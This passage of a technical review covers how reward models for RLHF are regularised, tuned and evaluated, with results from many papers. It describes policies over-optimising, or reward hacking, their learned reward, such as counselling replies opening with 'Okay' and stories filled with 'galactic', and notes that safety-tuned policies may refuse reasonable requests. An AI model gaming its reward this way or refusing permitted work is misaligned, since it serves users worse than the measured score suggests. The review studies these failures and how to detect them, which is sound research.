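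*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) questions whether explicit pessimism is needed. It proves that a policy trained on the plain estimate can come within a small error of the optimum using a number of comparisons proportional to one over that error, which matches earlier results for pessimistic methods. The proof includes the KL penalty in the objective and uses the fact that every candidate for the best policy then stays within a fixed ratio of the starting model's probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and beta at 0.1, that ratio can be as high as e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee may be of little use when the KL penalty is weak. Rashidinejad and Tian's counterexamples don't contradict this result, because they measure true reward without the KL penalty.

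A developer who can still collect labels also has reason to collect more when a reward is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference z has the largest value of √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), the pair that past comparisons cover least. In the example, one more comparison between B and R would lower B's penalty from 0.89 to 0.82, while one more between A and R would lower A's only from 0.200 to 0.199.

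## Setting the strength of the penalty and checking the fitted model

Nearly every method described so far has a setting that the developer must choose, such as a penalty weight, a flip rate or a multiplier on uncertainty. This choice has to be based on labels that the model has not trained on, because the training loss is lowest with no penalty.

### Held-out likelihood and cross-validation

The standard procedure is to set some pairs aside, fit the reward model to the rest at several values of lambda, and keep the value with the lowest loss on the held-out pairs. Glickman computes this loss without the penalty, because the aim is to predict labels.

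Held-out loss is a better guide than held-out accuracy because it depends on the size of the margins. Suppose that in every held-out pair, 80% of people prefer the response that the model ranks higher. The accuracy is 80% whatever the margins are. If all the margins are equal, the loss is 0.52 at a margin of 0.90, 0.50 at 1.386, 1.01 at 5 and 2.00 at 10. Giving each response a probability of 50% yields a loss of 0.69, so a model with very large margins can rank responses well and still have a higher loss than this.

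Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, or folds, and holds out each in turn. This uses every label for testing, but five folds and eight values of lambda require 40 fits. That is easy for a linear layer on frozen features but takes a great deal of compute for a 70-billion-parameter network, so a single held-out set is often the only practical choice. With 2,000 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. Glickman recommends looking at the whole curve of held-out loss against lambda. A flat curve means many values predict about equally well. He also warns that a very small or highly separated dataset may not contain enough information for a stable choice.

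A developer should split the data to match the intended use. Varin and Firth hold out whole rounds of a tournament, and Glickman suggests holding out every comparison that involves certain teams if the goal is to predict results for newcomers. For a reward model, a developer can similarly hold out all the pairs from certain prompts or all the responses from certain language models. A policy in training resembles a newcomer because its responses drift away from those in the data. A lambda that works best on familiar responses may therefore be too small for policy training.

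The number of training epochs should be chosen the same way. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models with many combinations of starting model, data and settings. Of the 18 best, eight had been trained for two epochs, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

Held-out labels contain the same kinds of error as training labels. If 10% of them have been reversed at random, the plain held-out loss is lower for a model that also predicts the reversed labels. A developer who trains with a likelihood that accounts for label errors should therefore use it for evaluation too. Changing lambda cannot correct a bias that both sets share.

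### Empirical Bayes

A squared penalty implies a normal prior on the strengths. Empirical Bayes chooses the lambda that makes the observed results most probable, averaged over that prior. With many items this average is a difficult integral, which Varin and Firth avoid by using pairs of comparisons that share an item. An item that beats one opponent will probably beat another if strengths differ widely, but the two results are unrelated if all strengths are equal.

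Let c be the number of couples in which the shared item won both comparisons or lost both, and d the number in which it won one and lost the other. Then

tau = (c - d)/(c + d)

lambda = (1 - 2 × sin(90° × tau)) / sin(90° × tau)

With 600 couples of the first kind and 400 of the second, tau is 0.2 and lambda is 1.24. Lambda is zero when tau is 1/3 and grows without limit as tau falls to zero. The formula assumes the Thurstone-Mosteller model, whose scale is more compressed, so the equivalent lambda for a Bradley-Terry fit would be about 0.45. In Varin and Firth's simulations, a version with a small-sample adjustment predicted results almost exactly as well as cross-validation, without refitting.

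Preference data for language models seldom suit this method. If each response appears in only one pair, there are no couples to count. The method also needs comparisons that people made independently, which rankings do not provide. In a ranking of three responses, the top one wins twice, the bottom one loses twice and the middle one wins once and loses once, so c is 2, d is 1 and tau is exactly 1/3. Tau is the same for rankings of any length, so the basic formula always gives a lambda of zero.

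### A band above the training loss

Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model while new labels kept arriving, which makes it awkward to search over fixed penalties. They held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, as a validation set for each network in their ensemble. They then adjusted the squared penalty on the network's weights to keep validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times training loss. A higher ratio means that the network fits its training labels much better than new ones and needs a stronger penalty, while a lower ratio means that the penalty can be weaker.

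This rule limits overfitting but does not find the best lambda. A model with a training loss of 0.30 and a validation loss of 0.45 satisfies it, and so does one with losses of 0.53 and 0.60, although the first model predicts new labels much better.

### A noise budget from annotator agreement

Morozov's form of regularisation needs an estimate of how badly the true rewards would fit the labels, and agreement between annotators can supply one. Suppose two people judge a pair independently, and each gives the majority's answer with probability q. They agree with probability q² + (1 - q)². In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, then

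q = (1 + √(2 × 0.726 - 1))/2 = 0.836

so each labeller gives the majority answer about 84% of the time. A model that knew this probability exactly would have an average loss of -q log q - (1 - q) log(1 - q), or 0.45.

The lowest loss achievable without overfitting can be smaller if pairs differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people agree half the time on an evenly split pair, so these pairs would have to make up 54.8% of the data for overall agreement to be 72.6%. Each evenly split pair has a loss of 0.693 and the unanimous pairs have none, so the average is 0.38. Real data are probably nearer the figure for equally difficult pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. An equal mix of pairs at those two levels would have a minimum loss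 of 0.44.

A training loss well below 0.38 therefore means the network is fitting noise. The developer should compute this loss on the training pairs after training, without any penalty or smoothing, because the loss reported during the first epoch comes from pairs the network has not yet learned. By the same reasoning, held-out accuracy has a ceiling somewhere between 73% and 84%. Christiano and colleagues' band is slightly too loose by this standard, because it allows a training loss of 0.33 when the validation loss is 0.50.

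The budget depends on who or what supplied the labels. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports agreement of nearly 80% among people on 300 sampled pairs and over 90% among language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

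| Who judged each pair | Agreement | Lowest honest loss |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers | 72.6% | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| Other labellers hired for InstructGPT | 77.3% | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| People, in *TaP* | about 80% | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| Language models, in *TaP* | 90% | 0.14 to 0.21 |
| The same person twice, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68.0% | 0.44 to 0.50 |

The last row comes from a small sample and an unusual task, judging how chatbots use what they remember about a person. Still, it suggests that disagreement arises partly because people are inconsistent in their own judgements, as well as because their tastes differ.

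Agreement measures how repeatable labels are, not whether they are right. Annotators who all favour long answers will agree more often, which lowers the estimated noise. If a language model labels the pairs and always gives the same label to the same pair, the lowest loss a reward model can reach without overfitting is zero, even if many of the labels are wrong.

### Five checks on the fitted model

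The checks below are ordered roughly by how much work they take, starting with the least. The first three need only a fitted model and some labelled pairs, the fourth needs another round of training, and the fifth needs new responses and a second source of judgement.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Distribution of margins | Margins on training pairs far exceed those on held-out pairs, or nearly all margins are close to zero |
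| 2. Calibration curve | The preferred response wins much less often than the model predicts |
| 3. Accuracy on unseen prompts and unseen response models | Accuracy drops sharply, or falls below 50% when style and content conflict |
| 4. Accuracy after deliberate label flips | Accuracy falls steeply at a low flip rate, and the model agrees with the flipped labels |
| 5. Gold reward as selection pressure grows | The estimated reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off or falls |

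For the first check, annotator agreement is again a reference point. If 84% of people agree on a typical pair, its margin should be about 1.6. The relative sizes of reward differences matter too. One part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to test whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

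Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, explain how to draw a calibration curve for pairs. They enter each pair twice, once in each order, and group the entries by the predicted probability that the first response wins. They then compare each group's average prediction with the share of entries in which the first response won. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

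Part of this error may come only from the scale of the rewards. *WildReward* (2026) converts each margin D to a probability with s(a × D + b), fits a and b on half of the test pairs and measures calibration on the other half. A fitted a of 0.2 would mean that the raw margins are five times too large, and dividing every reward by five would correct this. The error that remains after rescaling reveals more about the regulariser. *WildReward* also recomputes accuracy after dropping pairs with small margins. If accuracy does not rise, the margins carry little information about confidence.

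A model that predicts 50% for every pair has no calibration error, so a low error is not enough to show that a model is good. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's training labels cut the error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise made an overconfident model less confident. Calibration matters most when a reward stands for a probability of success. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model of this kind for software engineering agents and shows that systematic errors in such scores also bias the average policy update.

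The third check should vary the prompts and the response models separately, as the four validation sets for BSR did. It should also separate style from content. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench. The model scored 87.6% when the better response was also longer or more heavily formatted, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when the worse response had the more elaborate style. The overall score of 66.9% does not show this failure. Ordinary held-out pairs may not show it either, because the longer response wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. Reweighting the training pairs to correct the bias raised accuracy on the hardest group to 56.6%, but the overall score hardly changed.

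For the fourth check, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in four datasets. Reward models built on Llama 2 7B kept 94.6% of their original accuracy on LMSYS, 93.3% on UltraFeedback, 84.9% on SafeRLHF and 78.9% on HH-RLHF. The researchers call all four datasets fairly robust, but the HH-RLHF figure is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because a model that starts at 70% accuracy would keep 71% of it by guessing at random. They also found that flipping labels moved predicted probabilities towards 50%, mostly without reversing the predictions, so accuracy can stay high while the margins shrink towards zero.

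A well-regularised model's predictions should also contradict most of the flipped training labels, and a model that gives those labels large positive margins has memorised them. Sun and colleagues' simulated labels, which contain more errors when two responses have similar scores, make this test more realistic than uniform flips do.

The simplest way to run the fifth check is best-of-n sampling with increasing n. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n - (n - 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how far this can usefully go. In their model, gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation sigma, and each prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in gold reward is at most

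sigma × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first term in the minimum limits how far a policy can move towards good responses within its budget. The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the largest of N normal values is about sigma × √(2 log N) above the average. If M is 100,000 and p is 1%, raising the KL budget above 7.6 brings no further guaranteed benefit, and ten times more data raises that limit by only 2.3. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget as data accumulate than for setting the initial budget.

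Best-of-n tests can still miss problems that appear in policy training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three baseline reward models performed similarly at selecting the best of n responses, but the policies trained on two of them with PPO soon deteriorated, as measured by the gold reward model. A short policy run is therefore worth doing before a long one.

### Why accuracy is not enough

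Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but policy training also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the rewards for a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses.

Suppose a policy gives responses A and B about equally often and almost never gives C. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and -1, and another scores them 1, 0.98 and -1. Both models rank the responses perfectly, and their scores span the same range. The reward variance is about 0.25 under the first model and 0.0001 under the second, and the initial push from B towards A is 50 times weaker under the second. With beta at 0.1, the best policy gives A about 22,000 times as often as B under the first model, but only 1.22 times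 as often under the second.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power -1/3. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy, while a model that gets almost every ranking wrong can be fast if it scores one good response far above the rest.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the trained models, the compressed one and the true reward, all on a common scale.

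| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, using a learned reward model even worked better than using the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation does not establish a general rule, because there were only six reward models and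 one was built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

A penalty can slow policy training by flattening the rewards for the policy's usual responses. Algorithms such as PPO make a response more likely according to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. When these differences are small, sampling noise and the KL penalty can outweigh them. Halving the KL coefficient beta compensates for a penalty that halves every margin, but no single multiplier can correct one that flattens the rewards for common responses and leaves large gaps elsewhere. Multiplying all the rewards also amplifies the noise in the updates, and it did not change the results in Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

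Slow training is not always a fault, because the penalty should produce a small margin when the labels barely support a difference between A and B. Before policy training, a developer can sample several responses per prompt from the starting model, put the rewards on a common scale, and compare their variance at each lambda. A sharp fall in variance is a warning if margins also shrink on pairs where annotators clearly agree.

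Ranking errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can stall on a mediocre response that it already gives more often than the best one. In the paper's example, the best response has a true reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others -1. Training on these rewards first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response. If the mediocre response is wrongly scored at -1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

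### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses to each question in seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the average result and the RewardBench 2 score was 0.87.

Benchmark scores are much less closely linked to the results of policy training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The exceptions were reward models built on a different branch of the Llama family from the policy, or trained on a different mixture of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores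 but did little to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which may hide differences in how soon policies begin to over-optimise.

In other comparisons too, benchmark scores were a poor guide to the results of policy training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with those results. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models that write out their judgements had comparable scores on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both runs.

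Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They tried several versions of accuracy, including one that does not penalise a ranking error when the rejected response scores below the policy's average reward, because training will seldom make such a response more likely. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. In the robot experiments on adaptive scaling, choosing reward models by accuracy gave worse policies than choosing them by the policy's return. When two values of lambda give similar held-out losses, training a policy briefly with each and having people or a separate gold model judge the results gives better evidence than another accuracy score.

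## What the penalties have done for fine-tuned language models

The direct way to test a regularised reward or loss is to train one policy with it and another with the unregularised version, then compare their responses. The table lists results from such comparisons.

| Method | Policy and training | Measure | Plain | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | Qwen2.5 1.5B, RLOO | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 8.4% | 9.0% |
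| BNRM | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PPO | average of eight benchmarks | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| BNRM | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B, PPO | average of eight benchmarks | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| SelectiveRM | Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | average of three safety scores | 0.534 | 0.566 |
| SelectiveRM | Llama 2 7B, GRPO | average of three safety scores | 0.840 | 0.860 |
| CleanRM | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | average of three safety scores | 0.516 | 0.686 |
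| CleanRM | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | average of three safety scores | 0.461 | 0.618 |
| R3M | Llama 2 7B, DPO on dialogue | win rate against the starting model | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| R3M | Llama 2 7B, DPO on summaries | win rate against the starting model | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| Adaptive scaling | Llama 2 7B, DPO on dialogue | win rate against the starting model | 53.4% | 56.0% |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are reinforcement learning algorithms that compare each response with others to the same prompt. The regularised version did better in nine of the ten rows, but every result is a single figure with no spread across repeated policy runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

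### Two experiments with BSR

Hong and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B with two reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B, one trained with the plain loss and one with BSR. ArmoRM, which had labelled the reward models' training pairs, also served as the gold reward. Each policy's score from its own reward model kept rising over the five epochs. The gold reward also kept rising with BSR but levelled off in the second half of training with the plain loss, as one would expect if BSR delays over-optimisation. However, they plot the gold reward on a normalised scale, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

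In the second experiment, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with 8-billion-parameter reward models. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a policy's responses with those of a reference model. The paper's abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate and a 40% reduction in response length. The 7% is a relative increase, from 8.41% with the plain reward to 9.02% with BSR, or 0.61 percentage points.

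AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and a gain of 0.61 points could easily be due to chance. The policy's win rate before reinforcement learning was 2.59%, so about 90% of the total improvement came from reinforcement learning itself and at most 10% from BSR.

BSR had a more striking effect on length. Responses averaged 2,247 characters before reinforcement learning, 2,180 with the plain reward and 1,337 with BSR, which is about 40% shorter than either of the others. The win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and without that correction the BSR policy might well have scored lower than the plain-reward policy. Still, equally good answers that are about 40% shorter would be an improvement for most users.

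BSR may not be the only cause of this. The plain reward model was Skywork's released checkpoint, so other differences in how the two reward models were trained could also have affected length.

### Results for GRM, InfoRM, centring and BNRM

The earlier evidence, from 2023 and 2024, is mostly favourable but harder to attribute to a penalty. Yang and colleagues reported that GRM reduced over-optimisation against a gold reward in both best-of-n selection and PPO training. Miao and colleagues reported that GPT-4 preferred responses from a policy trained with InfoRM to those from one trained with a standard reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used centring to put the members of an ensemble on one scale, so their policy results do not isolate the effect of centring.

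Duan and colleagues later tested InfoRM alongside their own Bayesian method, BNRM. They used PPO on 20,000 instruction prompts to fine-tune two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, then measured accuracy on eight benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. Fine-tuning with InfoRM changed each model's average accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. This suggests that the benefit Miao and colleagues found is not a general gain in ability. The two results are compatible, since a policy can write more appealing responses without answering more test questions correctly.

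For BNRM, the paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the two starting models. These figures are too high because the printed average for each starting model is lower than the actual average of its eight scores. Recalculating the averages from the scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points.

Most of the larger gain comes from two benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 33% to 72% on TriviaQA, which tests trivia, and from 67% to 83% on RACE, which tests reading comprehension. The average on the other six rose by only 0.6 points. Training on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the jump on TriviaQA may reflect a change in how the policy presents its answers.

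With the second model, BNRM finished 0.5 points behind the plain Skywork reward, despite its extra training on top of the Skywork model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 72.5% to 60.7%.

Comparisons of whole responses gave a better result. On the prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the BNRM policy's response 50% of the time and the starting model's 22% of the time. Two human experts each judged 50 pairs. One chose the BNRM policy 26 times and the starting model 21 times, while the other chose them 25 and 10 times. These comparisons show that PPO with BNRM improved the model, but not that the Bayesian prior helped, because the BNRM policy wasn't compared with one trained on the plain reward.

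### Safety training on noisy labels

The largest gains come from methods that correct wrong labels. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF after flipping some of its labels, then used each one to fine-tune a policy with GRPO. DeepSeek-V3 scored the responses for safety on three sets of harmful or adversarial prompts. SelectiveRM raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on one of these sets, HarmBench, from 0.727 to 0.745. The gains for Llama 2 7B were smaller, perhaps because it already scored 0.953 on HarmBench with the plain reward.

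Pan and colleagues report much larger effects in the later experiments on CleanRM. The HarmBench score rose from 0.665 to 0.794 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.522 to 0.696 for Llama 3.1 8B. TrainRef, which used the same trusted labels as CleanRM, reached 0.749 for Qwen and 0.667 for Llama, so much of the gain may come from having those labels.

SelectiveRM was tested in both papers, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on the setting. Averaged over the three safety tests, its gain over the plain reward was 0.02 to 0.03 in the first paper and 0.09 to 0.11 in the second. The papers used different policies and flipped labels in different ways, so the experiments do not show which difference mattered.

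The researchers flipped labels in every one of these experiments, so the results show that the methods can correct for a known kind of label error. The gain on the original labels may be much smaller, since an automatic checker flagged only 1.4% of the original PKU-SafeRLHF examples as potentially wrong.

The scores also measure only safety. A policy can become safer by refusing more requests, including reasonable ones, and a reward model trained on the severity of harm does little to discourage this. A matching test of helpfulness would show whether the corrected reward produced better judgement or more refusals.

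### Results from DPO

Bukharin and colleagues also built a DPO version of R3M, which puts each pair's offset into the DPO loss. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. For each task, Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's responses to 800 prompts with those of the model before DPO. These experiments used the original labels, so they are more relevant to ordinary data than the safety results.

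| Method | Dialogue, win rate | Dialogue, wins minus losses | Summaries, win rate | Summaries, wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 48.7 | 57.7% | 48.7 |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 46.9 | 53.9% | 41.6 |
| IPO | 54.5% | 36.4 | 55.1% | 36.1 |
| DPO after filtering the data | 55.1% | 34.9 | 62.6% | 52.1 |
| R3M | 64.1% | 52.6 | 62.1% | 51.0 |

R3M raised the win rate by a little over four points compared with DPO on both tasks. Its advantage is smaller after subtracting losses, because it turned some ties into losses as well as wins. On summaries, losses rose from 9.0% to 11.1%, so the net gain was only 2.3 points. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

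Data filtering trains an initial DPO model, drops the pairs with low learned margins and trains again, which takes twice as much computation. It did slightly better than R3M on summaries. On dialogue it did worse than plain DPO, possibly because it dropped too many useful disagreements.

There is some evidence that R3M neutralises wrong labels, as Claude 3 agreed with the human label less often on pairs that had a positive offset. But only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs had one, compared with 10.8% of the summary pairs, and the gain in win rate was about the same on both tasks. If discounting bad labels explained the whole gain, one would expect a larger gain on the summaries.

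The DPO version of adaptive scaling was tested on the same base model and the same two kinds of data, with Claude 2 as the judge. It also did better than plain DPO on both tasks. The variant with a quadratic term raised the win rate on dialogue from 53.4% to 56.0%. Plain DPO's win rate on dialogue was 6.5 points lower here than in the R3M experiments, so the judge and the training settings can matter more than either method, and win rates from different papers are not comparable.

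DPO results are only indirect evidence about reward models, because DPO learns only from the pairs in the dataset and never has to score new responses with the reward as the policy changes.

A change to the DPO loss also changes how far the policy moves, because the implicit reward and the policy are the same network. Capping the weight of surprising pairs could help by limiting how far the policy moves, even if the implied rewards were no more accurate. With the quadratic variant of adaptive scaling, the share of preferences the model predicted correctly fell from 54.4% to 53.6% while the win rate rose.

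### Comparisons that found little or no gain

Large developers have not settled on a modified loss. Llama 2's developers reported that a margin term based on rated preference strength raised the average accuracy of their helpfulness reward model by about half a point, with a larger gain on clear preferences. They also noticed that the term pushed rewards towards extremes, and warned that PPO can be sensitive to this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports dropping the term because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

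The theory predicts this for a method that mainly helps when data are scarce. GRM's advantage on RewardBench also shrank as its training set grew, at least with Mistral 7B. But a margin term enlarges the estimated margins, so the Llama 3 result provides little evidence about penalties that shrink them.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes how Skywork trained its reward models, compared the plain loss with several alternatives, including focal and hinge losses, and found that the plain loss did best overall. Skywork's developers put much of their effort into selecting preference pairs, which may have left less for a modified loss to correct.

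In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, weighting pairs by preference strength made reward models more accurate, while the margin term improved accuracy little or not at all. The team trained a policy using only its best reward model, so the experiments do not show whether the weighting improved the policy.

Duan and colleagues included a margin term and label smoothing among the baselines for BNRM. The next table shows how much each changed RewardBench accuracy, compared with the plain loss.

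| Starting model | Training pairs | Margin term | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | +1.6 | -3.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | -2.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | -2.9 | +1.7 |

On average, the margin term lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and label smoothing raised it by 0.4. The margin term helped one starting model and hurt the other with both amounts of data, so a developer could not have relied on results from one model to choose a loss for the other. BNRM improved accuracy in all four settings, by 2.0 to 8.0 points.

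All of these comparisons measure the accuracy of reward models, which is weak evidence for or against regularisation because accuracy can stay the same while the policy changes. BSR, for example, left overall accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged but produced a policy that wrote very differently.

### The scale of the rewards

Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling beta, so a regulariser that shrinks rewards can appear to help merely because beta was too low for the unregularised reward.

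The effect can be large. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation sigma. The KL divergence of the best policy from the starting model is then sigma²/(2 × beta²). Its square root, d, is proportional to sigma, so halving the rewards halves d. Suppose also that the gold reward follows the curve d(a - b·d), which Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, with a = 1 and b = 0.1. If the plain reward takes the policy to d = 8, the gold reward is 1.6. If a regulariser halves all the rewards, the policy reaches only d = 4, where the gold reward is 2.4. Doubling beta would produce the same 50% improvement that seems to come from the regulariser.

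Hong and colleagues used a beta of 0.05 for both rewards in each experiment. In the AlpacaEval experiment, the plain reward rose from about -11 to -5 during training and the BSR reward from about -1 to 1. If the two rewards differ only in scale, which the win rate alone cannot rule out, using BSR had the same effect as keeping the plain reward and raising beta to about 0.15.

A weaker push should leave a policy closer to its starting point, yet the BSR policy moved much further from the original length than the other policy. The two reward models probably also differ in how they score length, which would be consistent with BSR's higher accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

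Scale is a less likely explanation in the gold-reward experiment, because both learned rewards rose by roughly two units and the plots extend to similar KL divergences, about 17 for the plain reward and 15 for BSR. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence would show whether scale was responsible, but the paper plots it against training time.

A fair test would train policies at several values of beta for each reward and compare their gold rewards at the same KL divergence. Comparing the best checkpoint from each run approximates this with less compute. A policy passes through smaller KL divergences before it reaches larger ones, so if the plain reward's only fault is that it moves the policy too far, an earlier checkpoint should be good.

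Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because rescaling the rewards changes neither which response is chosen nor the distance from the starting model. Duan and colleagues report that choosing with the plain reward led to over-optimisation as n grew, while BNRM stayed aligned with the gold reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues' error likelihood also improved the choice among 20 responses, even without added label flips. At least some regularised rewards therefore rank responses better, in addition to being smaller.

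The effect of reward scale also depends on the training algorithm. The original form of GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, which cancels the overall scale. If the SelectiveRM and CleanRM experiments used this form, a change of scale cannot explain their gains.

### Tuning, judges and the age of the models

Most of these comparisons gave the new method more chances to do well than the baseline. Hong and colleagues trained reward models with three different weights on BSR and picked one by its RM-Bench results, while the plain reward model was a single finished checkpoint. Adaptive scaling adds several settings to DPO, and its reported win rates come from the model with the highest win rate. R3M adds only lambda, and Bukharin and colleagues found that values near the chosen one also beat plain DPO, so its advantage is less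 likely to be due to a lucky choice of lambda.

Trying more settings can produce a gain of this size by chance. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each configuration's measured win rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The highest measured win rate among two configurations will exceed the true rate by about 1 point on average, and the highest among 12 by about 2.8. The method with 12 configurations would therefore appear nearly two points better. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes this advantage.

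Language models judged almost all of the responses, and such judges tend to favour longer ones. The AlpacaEval results correct for length, but the win rates for R3M and adaptive scaling do not. Without the average response lengths, it is hard to know whether these policies produced better answers or only longer ones. This matters even more for summaries, since a longer summary can easily include more of the post and still be worse.

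The policies are also small, at 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and several are old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the policy in the BSR experiments won fewer than one in ten comparisons even after training. Larger models may exploit errors in a reward model that these policies could not, which would make regularisation more valuable. But reward models built on stronger language models may also make fewer errors. The existing experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

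### Penalties added while the policy trains

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its errors as the policy reveals them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their rewards. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes a description of at most one new habit. A smaller model then checks every response for the habits on the list. The reward used for training is

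r(x, y) - 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the response)

The method drops a habit from the list when it no longer appears in the sampled responses.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger policy than those in the earlier experiments, on clinical counselling and creative writing. Both reward models used the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They measured the quality of the responses with an outside benchmark for each task, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for creative writing.

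| Task | Training reward | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the language model was trained with the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repeating a word across responses does little harm to any one of them, so a reward model that scores each response separately has no basis for scoring them lower.

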